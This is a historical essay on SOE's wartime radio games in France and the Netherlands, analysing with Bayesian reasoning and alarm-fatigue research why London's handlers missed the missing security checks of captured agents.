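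### Rousset changes the languages

After the Germans arrested Rousset, the BUTLER operator, he tried to make their messages look wrong. He lied about his security checks and told them that he used English for his organiser, Garel, and French for two other agents, when he did the reverse.

The Germans sent London a message from Garel in English, and London only asked why he had changed languages. This detail comes from John Starr, another captured agent held at the SD's Paris headquarters. Rousset did not mention it when SOE questioned him. If Starr was right, someone in London noticed Rousset's warning but asked about it over the radio the Germans controlled. The Germans worked the BUTLER radio for nine months in all.

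### Noor Inayat Khan passes a test she never took

Noor Inayat Khan (field name Madeleine) was for a time F Section's only operator still at large around Paris. The Germans arrested her in October 1943, probably on the 13th, and found an exercise book in which she had copied out every message she had sent or received in France. Her orders had told her to be "extremely careful with the filing of your messages", which she may have taken to mean she should keep them. In *The courage of Noor Inayat Khan* (Engelsberg Ideas), the historian Helen Fry also thinks such a misunderstanding is possible.

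She refused to help the Germans and was especially anxious not to give away her checks, but they could work these out from the book. It also gave them a full record of how she wrote and what she and London had discussed, which Goetz had lacked with Norman. The German who worked her radio had been listening to her transmissions for months.

London was still suspicious, because she had been off the air for ten days and the tone of the new messages seemed slightly wrong. For two months F Section assumed she was probably a prisoner. According to History Learning Site, Buckmaster had set aside an earlier warning on 2 October, a signal that Madeleine was "in hospital", which was code for capture or great danger. She was probably arrested after that date, so either the signal meant she was in danger but still free, or one of the dates is wrong.

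Around Christmas, F Section added several questions about her family to its seasonal greetings, expecting that only she could answer them. After a delay, correct answers came back.

By then Noor was in prison in Germany, so the Germans must have got the information some other way. Foot guesses that she had chatted about her family to an interrogator who seemed sympathetic, or to another prisoner, without thinking that it mattered. The same kind of question had worked against Goetz in the Bloom case. In Noor's case the question was worse than no test, because a correct answer counted in the impostor's favour. The Germans also had time to look for the answer, unlike the operator in the Netherlands, who was caught by the "HH" trick because he replied by reflex.

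F Section again consulted Antelme, who had known her in Paris. He thought on balance she was free. London cautiously resumed supplies but sent only one of the twelve containers the Germans had asked for, and Goetz concluded that London had realized he was deceiving it. He changed his mind when an aircraft delivered half a million francs.

### Warnings arranged by word of mouth

In February 1944 F Section began sending agents to PHONO, the circuit that Noor's radio served. Four men parachuted in on the night of 7 February. One of them, an American operator called Robert Byerly, had agreed verbally with staff in London to send certain special messages if he had not been captured. His radio soon began transmitting, but the messages did not arrive.

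Antelme still wanted to go. He asked for a reception party because he no longer knew anyone in France whose address he could trust. At the end of the month he parachuted to another PHONO reception with Lionel Lee, his wireless operator, and Madeleine Damerment, his courier, and the Germans arrested all three. His orders told him to break off contact with PHONO as soon as possible after landing, so F Section had some doubt about the circuit, but this precaution could protect him only if the people waiting on the field were genuine.

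Foot calls Antelme's party "simply unlucky". That judgment seems too generous to F Section, since Byerly had gone to the same circuit three weeks earlier and failed to send the signals that would have shown he was free.

Lee gave London another chance to detect a captured radio. He told his captors to put his security checks in the wrong places, and they did. Their first message in his name, on 24 March, reported that Antelme had hurt his head on a container when he landed. Later messages described Antelme's supposed decline and death, so Goetz did not have to imitate a man London knew well.

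The signals staff marked every one of these messages "special check present". They evidently saw Lee's deliberate mistakes but did not notice that they were in the wrong places. Lee had given his warning from the first message, but the country section took it as an assurance that he was free.

Gerry Morel, a senior F Section officer who had served in France, thought from the start that the messages didn't read quite like Lee's. In mid-April he asked the signals directorate to look at them again, and it found its mistake. Secret WW2 Learning Network's *Captain Lionel Lee MC Croix de Guerre* dates the discovery to 4 May, but Foot cites internal minutes from 13 to 15 April, which are better evidence. F Section then concluded that the Germans had probably controlled PHONO for some time.

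Morel had also agreed special messages with Sabourin and with David Finlayson, a wireless operator in the March party, before they left for ARCHDEACON. London received neither man's special message. Malcher, an SOE historian, adds that messages did come from Finlayson's set, but without his personal code or any security check. London suspected that a German was operating the set and kept the channel open.

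These arrangements worked better than the ordinary checks because the agent made them privately with an officer who would be looking for the result. The Germans knew from years of experience to ask about deliberate spelling mistakes, but had less reason to ask about a sentence that Morel and Sabourin had agreed between themselves. An agent could send such a signal only after landing, though, so it could reveal a German reception party only after the Germans had caught someone.

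### Morel listens for an English voice

Morel then devised a test of ARCHDEACON itself. London announced that an officer would fly over in May and speak to Pickersgill by S-phone, a radio telephone that let someone on the ground talk to an aircraft overhead. To pass, the Germans needed a man who sounded like Pickersgill, not just a well-written telegram.

The Germans brought the real agent back from a prison in Poland. He attacked his guards with a broken bottle, killed two of them and jumped from a second-floor window before a sentry shot him. The Germans then turned to John Starr, who had been correcting the spelling and style of Goetz's messages. Starr went out to the field with them but refused at the last minute to speak. A German spoke instead, and Morel, listening in the aircraft, immediately recognised the accent. The supply drops to ARCHDEACON stopped.

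The checks on this radio had been correct for ten months, but one short conversation revealed that the Germans controlled it. If Starr had agreed to speak, the test might have been less conclusive, but the Germans would still have had to rely on a prisoner who could have warned Morel mid-sentence.

The test required an aircraft and crew to fly over occupied France, so F Section could hardly have run it for every odd message. It could have run it sooner for a circuit that was about to receive six agents, but until then ARCHDEACON had given it no particular cause for suspicion.

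### Did London keep the games going on purpose?

Robert Bourne-Paterson, Buckmaster's second-in-command, later wrote that F Section had continued deliveries to circuits it knew the Germans were running. The aim was to make the SD think London was still deceived, and so give new circuits time to establish themselves.

Bourne-Paterson's claim concerns only what F Section did with German-run radios once it had identified them. It is much narrower than the theory that British intelligence sacrificed PROSPER itself. In one version of that theory, Patrick Marnham argued in his book *War in the Shadows* that Claude Dansey, a senior MI6 officer, helped to bring about the circuit's destruction as part of a deception about an invasion in 1943. Coldspur's *The Fall of PROSPER*, a long study on an intelligence-history website, takes the argument seriously, but the historian Nigel Perrin found little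 solid evidence for it, and Suttill's son, who wrote his own book on the circuit, called it nonsense.

Foot accepts that this happened and considers it sound practice. The false circuits kept the SD's attention about a hundred miles inland from any likely invasion beach while F Section built up real ones in southern Normandy. F Section sent the German-run circuits about 8.6 million francs, or £43,000, which SOE could easily afford. But Foot does not accept that anyone meant to send agents to their deaths. He writes that for some weeks the German deception was more successful than the British realised.

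The dates support Foot's distinction. F Section still trusted ARCHDEACON when it sent the six agents in March 1944. The clearest contemporary evidence of a deliberate policy is a minute of 17 April, in which the staff, who had by then discovered the truth about Lee's checks, asked to stay in contact with PHONO to protect nearby circuits. Deliberate deception can therefore explain some of the later messages and supplies, but not the sending of the seventeen agents, who had all landed by 7 March.

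Even in April, while F Section was trying to deceive the Germans, it did not know which radios they controlled. It seems to have overlooked that ORATOR, one of the circuits it hoped to protect, had also gone to a PHONO reception and was in German hands. SOE's security and intelligence sections opposed continuing the contact, and the traffic soon ended.

The Germans were slow to notice that London had discovered the deception. On D-Day, 6 June 1944, they used the BUTLER radio to thank F Section for its large deliveries of arms. Buckmaster replied cheerfully overnight, asking them to suggest a landing ground near Berlin. The Germans executed almost all the captured agents involved in these radio games, most of them that September.

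## Was it reasonable to doubt a missing check?

Free agents also left out their checks, which gave the officers who carried on a serious argument. An officer who stopped work at every omission would have deprived free circuits of arms, money and people. How far this excuses the officers depends on how often free agents made the mistake, how likely capture was in the first place, and how much worse it was to drop an agent to the Germans than to keep a free circuit waiting.

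### Why free agents left the check out

A free operator had a practical reason to skip the check, because leaving it out made the message more likely to be readable. Foot points out in *SOE in France* that someone encoding in hiding who tried to make one deliberate mistake could easily make several more by accident, and London might then be unable to read the message at all.

Georges Bégué, later F Section's signals officer, is the clearest case. The section's war diary for May to October 1941 is full of messages from him in which the check was wrong or missing, although he was free when he sent them.

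London had similar trouble judging an operator's "fist", or style of keying Morse. The files that Foot read show many cases in which the receiving station noticed a new hand on the key because the agent had trained a local helper, but few in which it noticed at once that the enemy had taken over a set.

The telegram sent from Harry Peulevé's set on 12 March 1944 is the best single piece of evidence that it was reasonable to doubt a missing check. It lacked both checks but carried genuine news of arrests. If an officer had thrown it away because the checks were missing, an agent called Liewer might have travelled and been arrested too.

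But this telegram was a request to hold somebody back, whereas a German with a captured set usually wanted more agents and weapons. If a German had forged it, obeying would only have delayed Liewer's journey, so F Section could act on it without deciding whether Peulevé was free. F Section could not do that with a request for six agents, because obeying would deliver them to whoever was holding the set. The telegram is therefore a good reason to read messages that lack their checks, but it does little to justify parachuting in agents when such a message requests them.

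The officers in London also found out about false alarms more easily than about true ones. When a free agent left out his check, he might later come home and explain, or his circuit might keep blowing up railway lines, and the section could conclude that the alarm had been false. A captured agent who left it out could not tell them that the warning had been real. The check therefore probably seemed less reliable than it was.

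### How far a missing check should have raised suspicion

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. To apply it to the check, London would have needed to know the base rate, meaning the chance before reading the message that the operator had been captured, as well as how often captured operators left the check out and how often free ones did. Nobody can now recover these figures for SOE, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

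Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 100 (10%) come from captured radios. The check is missing from 80% of those, which gives 80 true alarms. Free operators forget it, or bad reception destroys it, in 30% of the other 900, which gives 270 false alarms. London sees 350 messages without a check, and 80 of the 350, or about 23%, come from captured radios. As a formula:

chance of capture after an omission = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

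Here p is the base rate, c is the share of captured agents' messages that lack the check, and f is the share of free agents' messages that lack it. The same formula works for a smoke detector or an AI monitor.

So a missing check more than doubles the probability that the agent has been captured, from 10% to 23%. But an officer who attributes it to carelessness will be right more than three-quarters of the time. This is the strongest form of the handlers' defence, and it is sound within its limits.

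Now suppose free operators leave the check out of only 2% of their messages. There are then 18 false alarms and 80 true ones, so a missing check means an 82% chance of capture. Captured operators behave as before, so the alarm has become convincing only because free operators take more care.

London had some control over that figure. If a section did not believe in the checks, its operators had little reason to take care with them in a freezing attic, and their omissions then confirmed the section's belief that the checks were useless. F Section could have prevented this by drilling operators before they left. Correcting operators over the radio was dangerous, as Gilbert Norman's case showed.

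The answer also depends on what else London knew. Before Norman's set came back on the air in June 1943, several sources had reported his arrest. If those reports had put the chance of capture at 50%, a missing check would have raised it to 73%, even if operators were careless about including it.

An operator's own record could matter just as much. Huub Lauwers had sent seventeen messages with the correct check before he first omitted it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives Lauwers an estimated rate of innocent omissions of one in nineteen, or about 5%. With the other invented numbers unchanged, his first missing check raises the chance that he had been captured from 10% to about 63%.

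For someone with Bégué's habits, the same calculation gives almost no evidence of capture, because an operator who nearly always leaves out the check when he is free cannot raise the alarm by leaving it out once he is caught.

| Invented case | Chance of capture beforehand | Free messages that lack the check | Chance of capture after one omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operators | 10% | 30% | 23% |
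| Careful operators | 10% | 2% | 82% |
| Careless operators, arrest already reported | 50% | 30% | 73% |
| One operator, after seventeen correct messages | 10% | about 5% | 63% |
| An operator who habitually omits it | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Although the check is missing from 80% of messages from captured radios in every case, the answers run from 10% to 82%, so no single verdict on the checks could have been right for every operator. F Section had good evidence about Bégué and applied it to everyone. N Section had equally good evidence for the opposite conclusion about Lauwers, but dismissed it for reasons that would have suited a much less careful operator.

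### How sure London needed to be before stopping

An officer who thinks that an agent is probably free may still have good reason to stop the drops. Suppose London halts deliveries to an operator who turns out to be free, and call the cost of this false stop F. Suppose instead that it carries on and the operator turns out to be a prisoner, and call the cost of this miss M. If P is the chance of capture, carrying on has an expected cost of P × M, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F. Stopping is the cheaper choice whenever:

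P > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is five times as bad as a false stop, London should halt the drops once the probability of capture exceeds one sixth, or about 17%. A missing check from a careless operator puts that probability at 23%, so it should halt them, even though it expects most such halts to prove unnecessary. The handlers' defence fails because, even if a missing check usually meant nothing, sending the next agent could still be wrong.

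Five to one is a cautious ratio. A false stop left a free circuit short of arms and money for some weeks, and could endanger its members if they were counting on the delivery. A miss usually led to an agent's death. It also gave the Germans weapons and perhaps another radio, which they could use to ask for more. With the careless operators' numbers, stopping is the right choice if a miss is at least 3.4 times as bad as a false stop.

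Someone defending SOE could reply that this reasoning would forbid sending any agent if a miss were bad enough. With a base rate of 10%, it does so once a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false stop, unless London has evidence that the particular operator is free. A correct check is such evidence. In the example, 650 messages arrive with the check in place, and only 20, about 3%, come from captured radios. So if a miss is between about 3.4 and 31 times as bad as a false stop, the best policy is to send the agent when the check is present and hold him back when it is missing. That covers most of the plausible range, even though free operators omit the check 30% of the time.

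A better reply is to dispute the 80% figure. If the Germans had forced the check out of most prisoners, so that only 40% of messages from captured radios lacked it, an omission would raise the chance of capture to just 13%. That is below the 17% threshold, so London could reasonably carry on. But a correct check would then also be weak evidence, since it would leave the chance of capture at nearly 9%. An officer who believed this had almost no evidence that any of his operators were free, and he needed another test before he sent anyone to meet them.

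London also had options short of stopping completely. It could hold back people but send supplies, send one container where the operator had asked for twelve, or parachute an agent well away from any reception committee. A short delay for a test does much less harm than abandoning a circuit, so less suspicion is needed to justify it. If a delay does a twentieth as much harm as losing an agent, it is worth imposing whenever the chance of capture exceeds 5%. N Section postponed sending an agent after Lauwers first omitted his check, but it soon sent the agent anyway, although nothing had happened in between to show that Lauwers was free.

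### When further omissions add little

Ten missing checks are far more alarming than one only if each omission has a separate cause, as when interference garbles one message on Monday and another on Thursday. Each new omission then multiplies the odds of capture. With the careless operators' numbers, three omissions in a row raise the chance of capture to 68%, and five raise it to 94%.

If operators omit the check out of habit, however, repeated omissions add no evidence of capture after the first. Suppose that 30% of free operators never include the check and the rest always do, while 80% of captured operators always withhold it. The first omission raises the chance of capture to 23%, and the chance is still 23% after the fiftieth, because a free operator who never includes the check and a captured one who always withholds it would both have kept leaving it out. Anyone who treated Bégué's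 omissions as independent evidence would have become certain within weeks that the Germans had him.

London could have tested the excuses for a missing check against its own files. If bad weather was to blame, the check should have returned when the weather improved. If the operator had a bad habit, the omissions should have begun with his first message. Lauwers's messages fitted neither pattern, since he had always included the check and then stopped including it altogether. Capture was the obvious explanation for such a lasting change, though a damaged set or failing nerves might conceivably have caused it.

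For many of the later Dutch radios, London had no messages from before the operator's capture to compare with later ones, because the Germans had caught these operators on landing. Several operators omitting their checks at the same time was also limited evidence of capture, because one bad training course could have caused all the omissions. But bad training could not explain Lauwers's missing check, and once London suspected his radio, it had reason to suspect every agent whose landing had been arranged over it.

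### What people do when most alarms are false

Bayes' rule and the cost threshold describe what an officer ought to do. Psychologists have studied how people actually react to repeated false alarms, and they often call the resulting loss of response the cry-wolf effect.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published the classic laboratory experiments on false alarms in 1984. He told volunteers that they would receive an intense electric shock and had them watch a clock count down to it while he measured their heart rate and skin conductivity. After he cancelled one threat, they reacted with less fear to the next. The more the new threat resembled the cancelled one, the more their fear response weakened. Explaining why the shock had not come did not restore their belief in the warning.

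In another version, volunteers could take protective action at any time during three minutes of successive warnings. Most of those who acted did so immediately after the first warning. If this carries over to other settings, an overseer who lets the first alarm pass is less likely to act on the third. But the comparison with SOE is loose, because the volunteers feared for themselves, whereas an officer in Baker Street was in no danger from the messages he read.

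Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied a situation closer to that of a busy country section. They gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and sounded cockpit alarms while they worked. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest used an all-or-none strategy.

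Matching is usually a mistake, though it can seem sensible. If a person cannot tell true alarms from false ones and answers a quarter of them, he will ignore about three quarters of the true ones. He should instead answer all of them or none, depending on how often they are true and how bad a miss is compared with a false stop. If a miss is five times as bad, he should answer every alarm of a kind that is true 25% of the time. The invented check for careless operators is nearly the same case, with 23% of its alarms true. An officer who behaved like most of the students would have followed up only about one missing check in four.

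Researchers also use "reliability" to mean how often an aid is right overall, including when it correctly gives no alarm. When danger is rare, this figure can be much higher than the share of alarms that are true. The careless operators' check classifies 710 of 1,000 messages correctly, or 71%, but only 23% of its alarms are true.

In this second sense, some research suggests that an aid does more harm than good below a certain level of reliability. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put that level at around 75%, drawing partly on a review that Wickens and Dixon published the same year. Below it, people may keep depending on the aid even when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe also found that pilots complied less with traffic alerts as false alarms became more common.

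The level corresponds to a d′ of 1.35, where d′ measures how well a detector distinguishes danger from safety. A detector with that score might catch 75% of dangers and raise a false alarm in 25% of safe cases. The careless operators' check, with rates of 80% and 30%, scores 1.37, which is almost exactly at that level.

This is a weaker defence of the handlers than it seems. In these studies, an aid does harm when people follow its advice over their own better judgment. SOE had that problem mainly with checks that were present, as when F Section took the "special check present" on Lionel Lee's messages as a sign that he was free. When a check was missing, officers often had little other evidence about the operator, and so had no better judgment for the alarm to override.

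A recent driving experiment suggests that slightly mistimed warnings can still help people. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 young drivers dashcam videos and asked them to report, as fast as they could, whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Three beeps made them faster, whether the beeps came half a second before the hazard or a tenth of a second after it began. However, every video contained a hazard, so the drivers never heard a false alarm. Song and Wolfe describe the earlier evidence on false alarms as mixed. Many studies found that false alarms made people respond less, but in some driving simulators, drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even when the false-alarm rate was above 20%.

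### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive care is an example of an extreme alarm load outside the laboratory. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients over 31 days in the five adult intensive-care units of a San Francisco hospital. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, most of which were silent text messages. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that warned of irregular heart rhythms against the other recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false.

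Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. But Drew and colleagues also describe a death, made public in 2010, in which a patient's monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the heart stopped. None of the staff on duty remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

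The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, so it cannot show how many true alarms they missed. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies that address this question more directly. It describes nurses who became indifferent, answered late or switched alarms off, and it cites a finding that 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because much of it is self-reported and the review included studies regardless of their quality.

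Much of the noise in San Francisco came from choices that the hospital could change. It had set its monitors to beep for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. In patients whose fibrillation persisted, the alarm kept sounding for a condition the staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding it only when the fibrillation starts or stops. London could likewise have given a missing check little weight if the operator had never used his check, and a great deal if he had suddenly stopped.

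### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

A high rate of false alarms does not always make people ignore the true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied the alerts that warn American controllers when two aircraft may come too close, in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They used radar records of 495 alerts to work out which were true and how controllers responded. Overall, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

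Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities and reaches the same conclusion.

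These were working professionals handling real traffic, so the finding is better evidence about overseers than an experiment with students would be. It also rules out any simple law that people stop listening once half the alarms are false. But controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens, so they can compare each alert with what they already know and dismiss only the false ones. SOE's officers had no such check, because they could see the message but not the operator, and could question him only over the radio that the Germans might be using.

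A rate of 45% is also moderate for air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. They based these estimates partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded. An alert that a controller wrongly ignored could therefore have been counted as a nuisance, so the figures are weak evidence that controllers were right to ignore the alerts.

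The worst case on record comes from West African upper airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from an eleven-month period to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). At that rate, an alert deserves a response only if ignoring a real conflict is more than about 156 times as bad as responding to a false alert. A glance at the radar screen easily meets that threshold, because it takes a few seconds and a collision could kill hundreds of people.

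When two flight paths were hard to picture, the American controllers relied more on the alert system to warn them of a conflict, but complied less with its warnings. A controller in that position is closer to an officer in Baker Street, who also depended on the warning most when he was least able to check it himself.

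## How did handlers explain the warnings away?

An officer can use a base rate sensibly only if he weighs the evidence for and against capture evenly, and people often fail to do this. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It includes several habits, and an officer could have one without the others. He might look only for signs that his operator was free, or look at all the evidence but be more sceptical of signs of capture. He might also respond to bad news by committing more resources to an operator he had chosen himself.

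### Looking for signs that the operator is free

Peter Wason ran the classic experiment on one-sided searching in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set he told them whether it fitted. Most students guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, which always fitted because the rule was only that the numbers had to increase. Six of the 29 named the rule without first naming a wrong one, and later experimenters have usually found a similarly low share.

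Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha reinterpreted this result in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They called the students' method positive testing, or trying cases where you expect the answer to be yes. This method is often sensible, and it can prove a guess wrong. It failed in Wason's task because the true rule was broader than the students' guess, so every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule.

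London had the same problem, because a free operator and a German with a captured set would both answer messages, acknowledge deliveries and report progress. France Antelme and the staff in Baker Street took the continuing messages from Gilbert Norman's set as a sign that he was free. Their reasoning was circular, because they could trust the messages only if he was free.

A useful test requires something that a free operator could supply and a German probably could not. The question about the "Green pub" that exposed Marcus Bloom's captured set was such a test, since a free Bloom would have known the answer. But it could also fail, as could Gerry Morel's demand to hear an agent's voice.

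Some of London's inquiries could produce only reassurance. When Leo Marks raised his doubts about the Dutch traffic, Seymour Bingham of N Section told him that all was well, but Bingham would have said so whether or not the radios were captured. In December 1943, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed intelligence for the British chiefs of staff, had orders to investigate German penetration of SOE. Three weeks later it declared F Section's position "satisfactory", although the Germans were then running at least three of the section's radios. The committee had accepted that the section checked its circuits frequently, but Foot writes in *SOE in France* that he cannot tell what persuaded it.

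By contrast, F Section sent Norman's set a question about where Francis Suttill was, which was a test the reply could fail. The reply was evasive, but the section didn't treat it as a failure until Antelme read through the messages.

Even a well-designed test can mislead an officer who overrates it. Suppose F Section thought there was an even chance that the Germans held Noor Inayat Khan when it radioed questions about her family at Christmas 1943, and that she would have answered correctly 95% of the time if free. If the Germans had a 5% chance of finding the answers, correct replies would cut the chance that she was a prisoner to 5%. If they had a 60% chance because they could get her or a fellow prisoner to chat, correct replies would cut it only to 39%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the section's conclusion depended on how well a prisoner could keep family details to herself,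 which it had no way of knowing.

### Judging bad signs more harshly

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied a different habit in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They chose 48 Stanford students, half firmly for capital punishment and half firmly against it, and gave each student two invented studies. One study found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

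Supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated how well two studies had been conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept welcome evidence easily and find fault with unwelcome evidence.

The finding has replicated well. Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) repeats the procedure with 118 people online. Supporters rated the two studies 4.0 and 0.8, and opponents rated them −0.6 and 2.3.

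A more famous claim from the 1979 experiment, that reading mixed evidence made the students' original views stronger, has not held up. It relied on the students' own estimates of how their views had changed, and there was no comparison group that had read something else. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people read on each side, people generally moved towards the evidence. For each contrary study they read, for example, conservatives became about half a point less confident, on a seven-point scale, that capital punishment reduces crime.

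So people can criticize unwelcome evidence and still learn from it. If SOE's officers were like these volunteers, each warning should have made them a little more suspicious, and enough warnings should have convinced them. Biased assimilation can explain why they were slow to believe the warnings, but it does not by itself explain why they ignored warnings from the Netherlands for fourteen months.

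*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports an experiment closer to SOE's position. It compared people who had chosen an investment that was now doing badly with people who had inherited the same investment. Those who had chosen it judged the information they found in a way that favoured the investment more, which partly explained why they put more money into it, but they did not search for information in a more one-sided way. Schultze and colleagues think a one-sided search is fairly easy to avoid, because a person can deliberately look at both sides, whereas uneven judgement happens quickly and without the person noticing. They cite earlier evidence that people pay more attention to unwelcome information and so find more faults in it.

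That fits F Section better than the idea that its officers refused to examine the warnings, since they argued about odd messages, consulted Antelme and set trick questions. Officers can examine a warning carefully and still be biased if they look only for reasons to doubt it.

The same paper cites two studies in which people who had selected a job applicant later rated that person's poor performance more kindly than others did. Country-section officers had recruited and briefed their agents, and often liked them. Foot thinks such officers too readily believed that "geese they have trained are swans". In December 1945, SOE's security staff described the sections' "natural unwillingness to regard any agent as lost".

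But personal attachment cannot be the whole explanation, because F Section's superiors hardly knew the agents and also failed to spot the captured radios. They were further from the daily radio traffic, though, so the comparison is imperfect.

### "Not the type"

Norman's case is the best-documented example of an officer's opinion of an agent outweighing the evidence. The receiving station had called Norman's first transmission after his arrest "unusual, hesitant" and suggested he might be sending under duress.

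In London, Antelme told Penelope Torr, who kept F Section's records, that he was sure Norman would have shot himself rather than talk or transmit under duress. Buckmaster pencilled "agree" beside the remark. He and Torr both knew Norman and concluded that he was not the type to give in.

This was some evidence, since Norman's training reports were mostly excellent and people who know a man well can sometimes predict what he will do. But Buckmaster and Torr considered whether Norman would send messages for the Germans. The Germans usually sent the messages themselves, so Buckmaster and Torr needed to know whether Norman was sending them at all.

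If Buckmaster was right that Norman would never send under duress, the hesitant transmission should have worried him more. In that case, either Norman was sending freely or someone else was at the key, and a stranger imitating his style might well have sounded unusual and hesitant. London instead used its faith in Norman to dismiss the station's doubts.

However, the handlers seem to have been open to changing their minds. Torr's note recording the "not the type" judgement is dated 5 August, and by 7 August Antelme's reading of the messages had won her and Buckmaster over. Antelme himself had been as sure of Norman as anyone, but he changed his mind after reading the messages.

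### Did bad news make London invest more?

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for starting it. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked about 240 business students to play the finance chief of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave the most to the chosen division when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

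This result has replicated much less reliably than biased assimilation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of escalation. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, but the Polish team left this step out. This may matter, because people may feel more bound by a decision they have defended in writing.

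Other attempts have had mixed results. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used methods from experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss. FORRT's public record of replications lists one mixed result and one failure in its entry for *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw.

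The wartime evidence for escalation is also thin. F Section cut its first delivery to Noor's set when it had doubts, and Charles Blizard postponed sending an agent after Huub Lauwers first left out his check. Both times, London first reacted to bad news by holding back. N Section did send more and more agents, but it was following the Plan for Holland, which called for the organisation to grow anyway.

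If responsibility for past decisions kept N Section going, a new head should have found it easier to stop. The drops continued under Bingham, but he had been Blizard's deputy, so the change of leadership is a poor test of that explanation.

### One explanation at a time

Almost every warning had an innocent explanation, most of them plausible. Foot describes how staff came to think of an agent as "old So-and-so", who was all right but "just a bit careless at times". Buckmaster showed a similar attitude after the war when he defended giving operators the benefit of the doubt. But the explanation usually covered one fact and did not account for another that London already had.

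| Warning | How London explained or treated it | What London also knew |
|---|---|---|
| Lauwers stops using his check, March 1942 | Poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or interference | He had used it correctly in seventeen messages |
| Norman's true check is missing, June 1943 | Carelessness, which called for a reprimand | Several sources had reported his arrest |
| A prisoner reports that eight Dutch agents are under arrest, June 1943 | The source might be unreliable | None of the people De Bruijne had supplied had come back |
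| Dourlein and Ubbink report that the Germans control the Dutch network, November 1943 | The Germans might have turned them | The accusation came over the radios they were warning about |

Warnings were easier to explain away one at a time, and an officer who did this could end up badly wrong even if he was reasonable about each one. Suppose he starts with a 10% chance that his operator is a prisoner, then receives four unrelated warnings, each twice as likely to come from a captured operator as from a free one. If he carries his suspicion forward from each warning to the next, the chance rises to 64%. If he explains each warning away and starts again from 10%, it never goes above about 18%.

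Three of the warnings about Norman could have had one innocent cause. A free operator whose chief had just been arrested might well go off the air for some days, send nervously when he came back, and forget one of his checks. These facts should therefore not count as three separate warnings, and the hesitant transmission is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears. But that cause would not explain the reports of Norman's own arrest, or his failure to tell London where Suttill was. London could have noticed this by writing down both possibilities, that Norman was free and that he had been captured, and checking each against everything it knew.

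In one case F Section acted on its doubts about some circuits but not about another. Antelme's orders for February 1944 told him to investigate a circuit around Rennes that London believed the Germans had broken up. London later told him to investigate the BUTLER circuit too, which it also seems to have suspected. It then sent him to a reception arranged by PHONO, a circuit whose radio it had distrusted for two months the previous autumn.

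### Are the warnings clear only in hindsight?

All these judgements come from people who know which radios the Germans had captured. Roberta Wohlstetter described the general problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. American officials had plenty of signs that Japan was about to act, including decoded diplomatic messages, but these were mixed in with many reports that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere, which Wohlstetter called noise. The reports that mattered were easy to pick out only after the attack.

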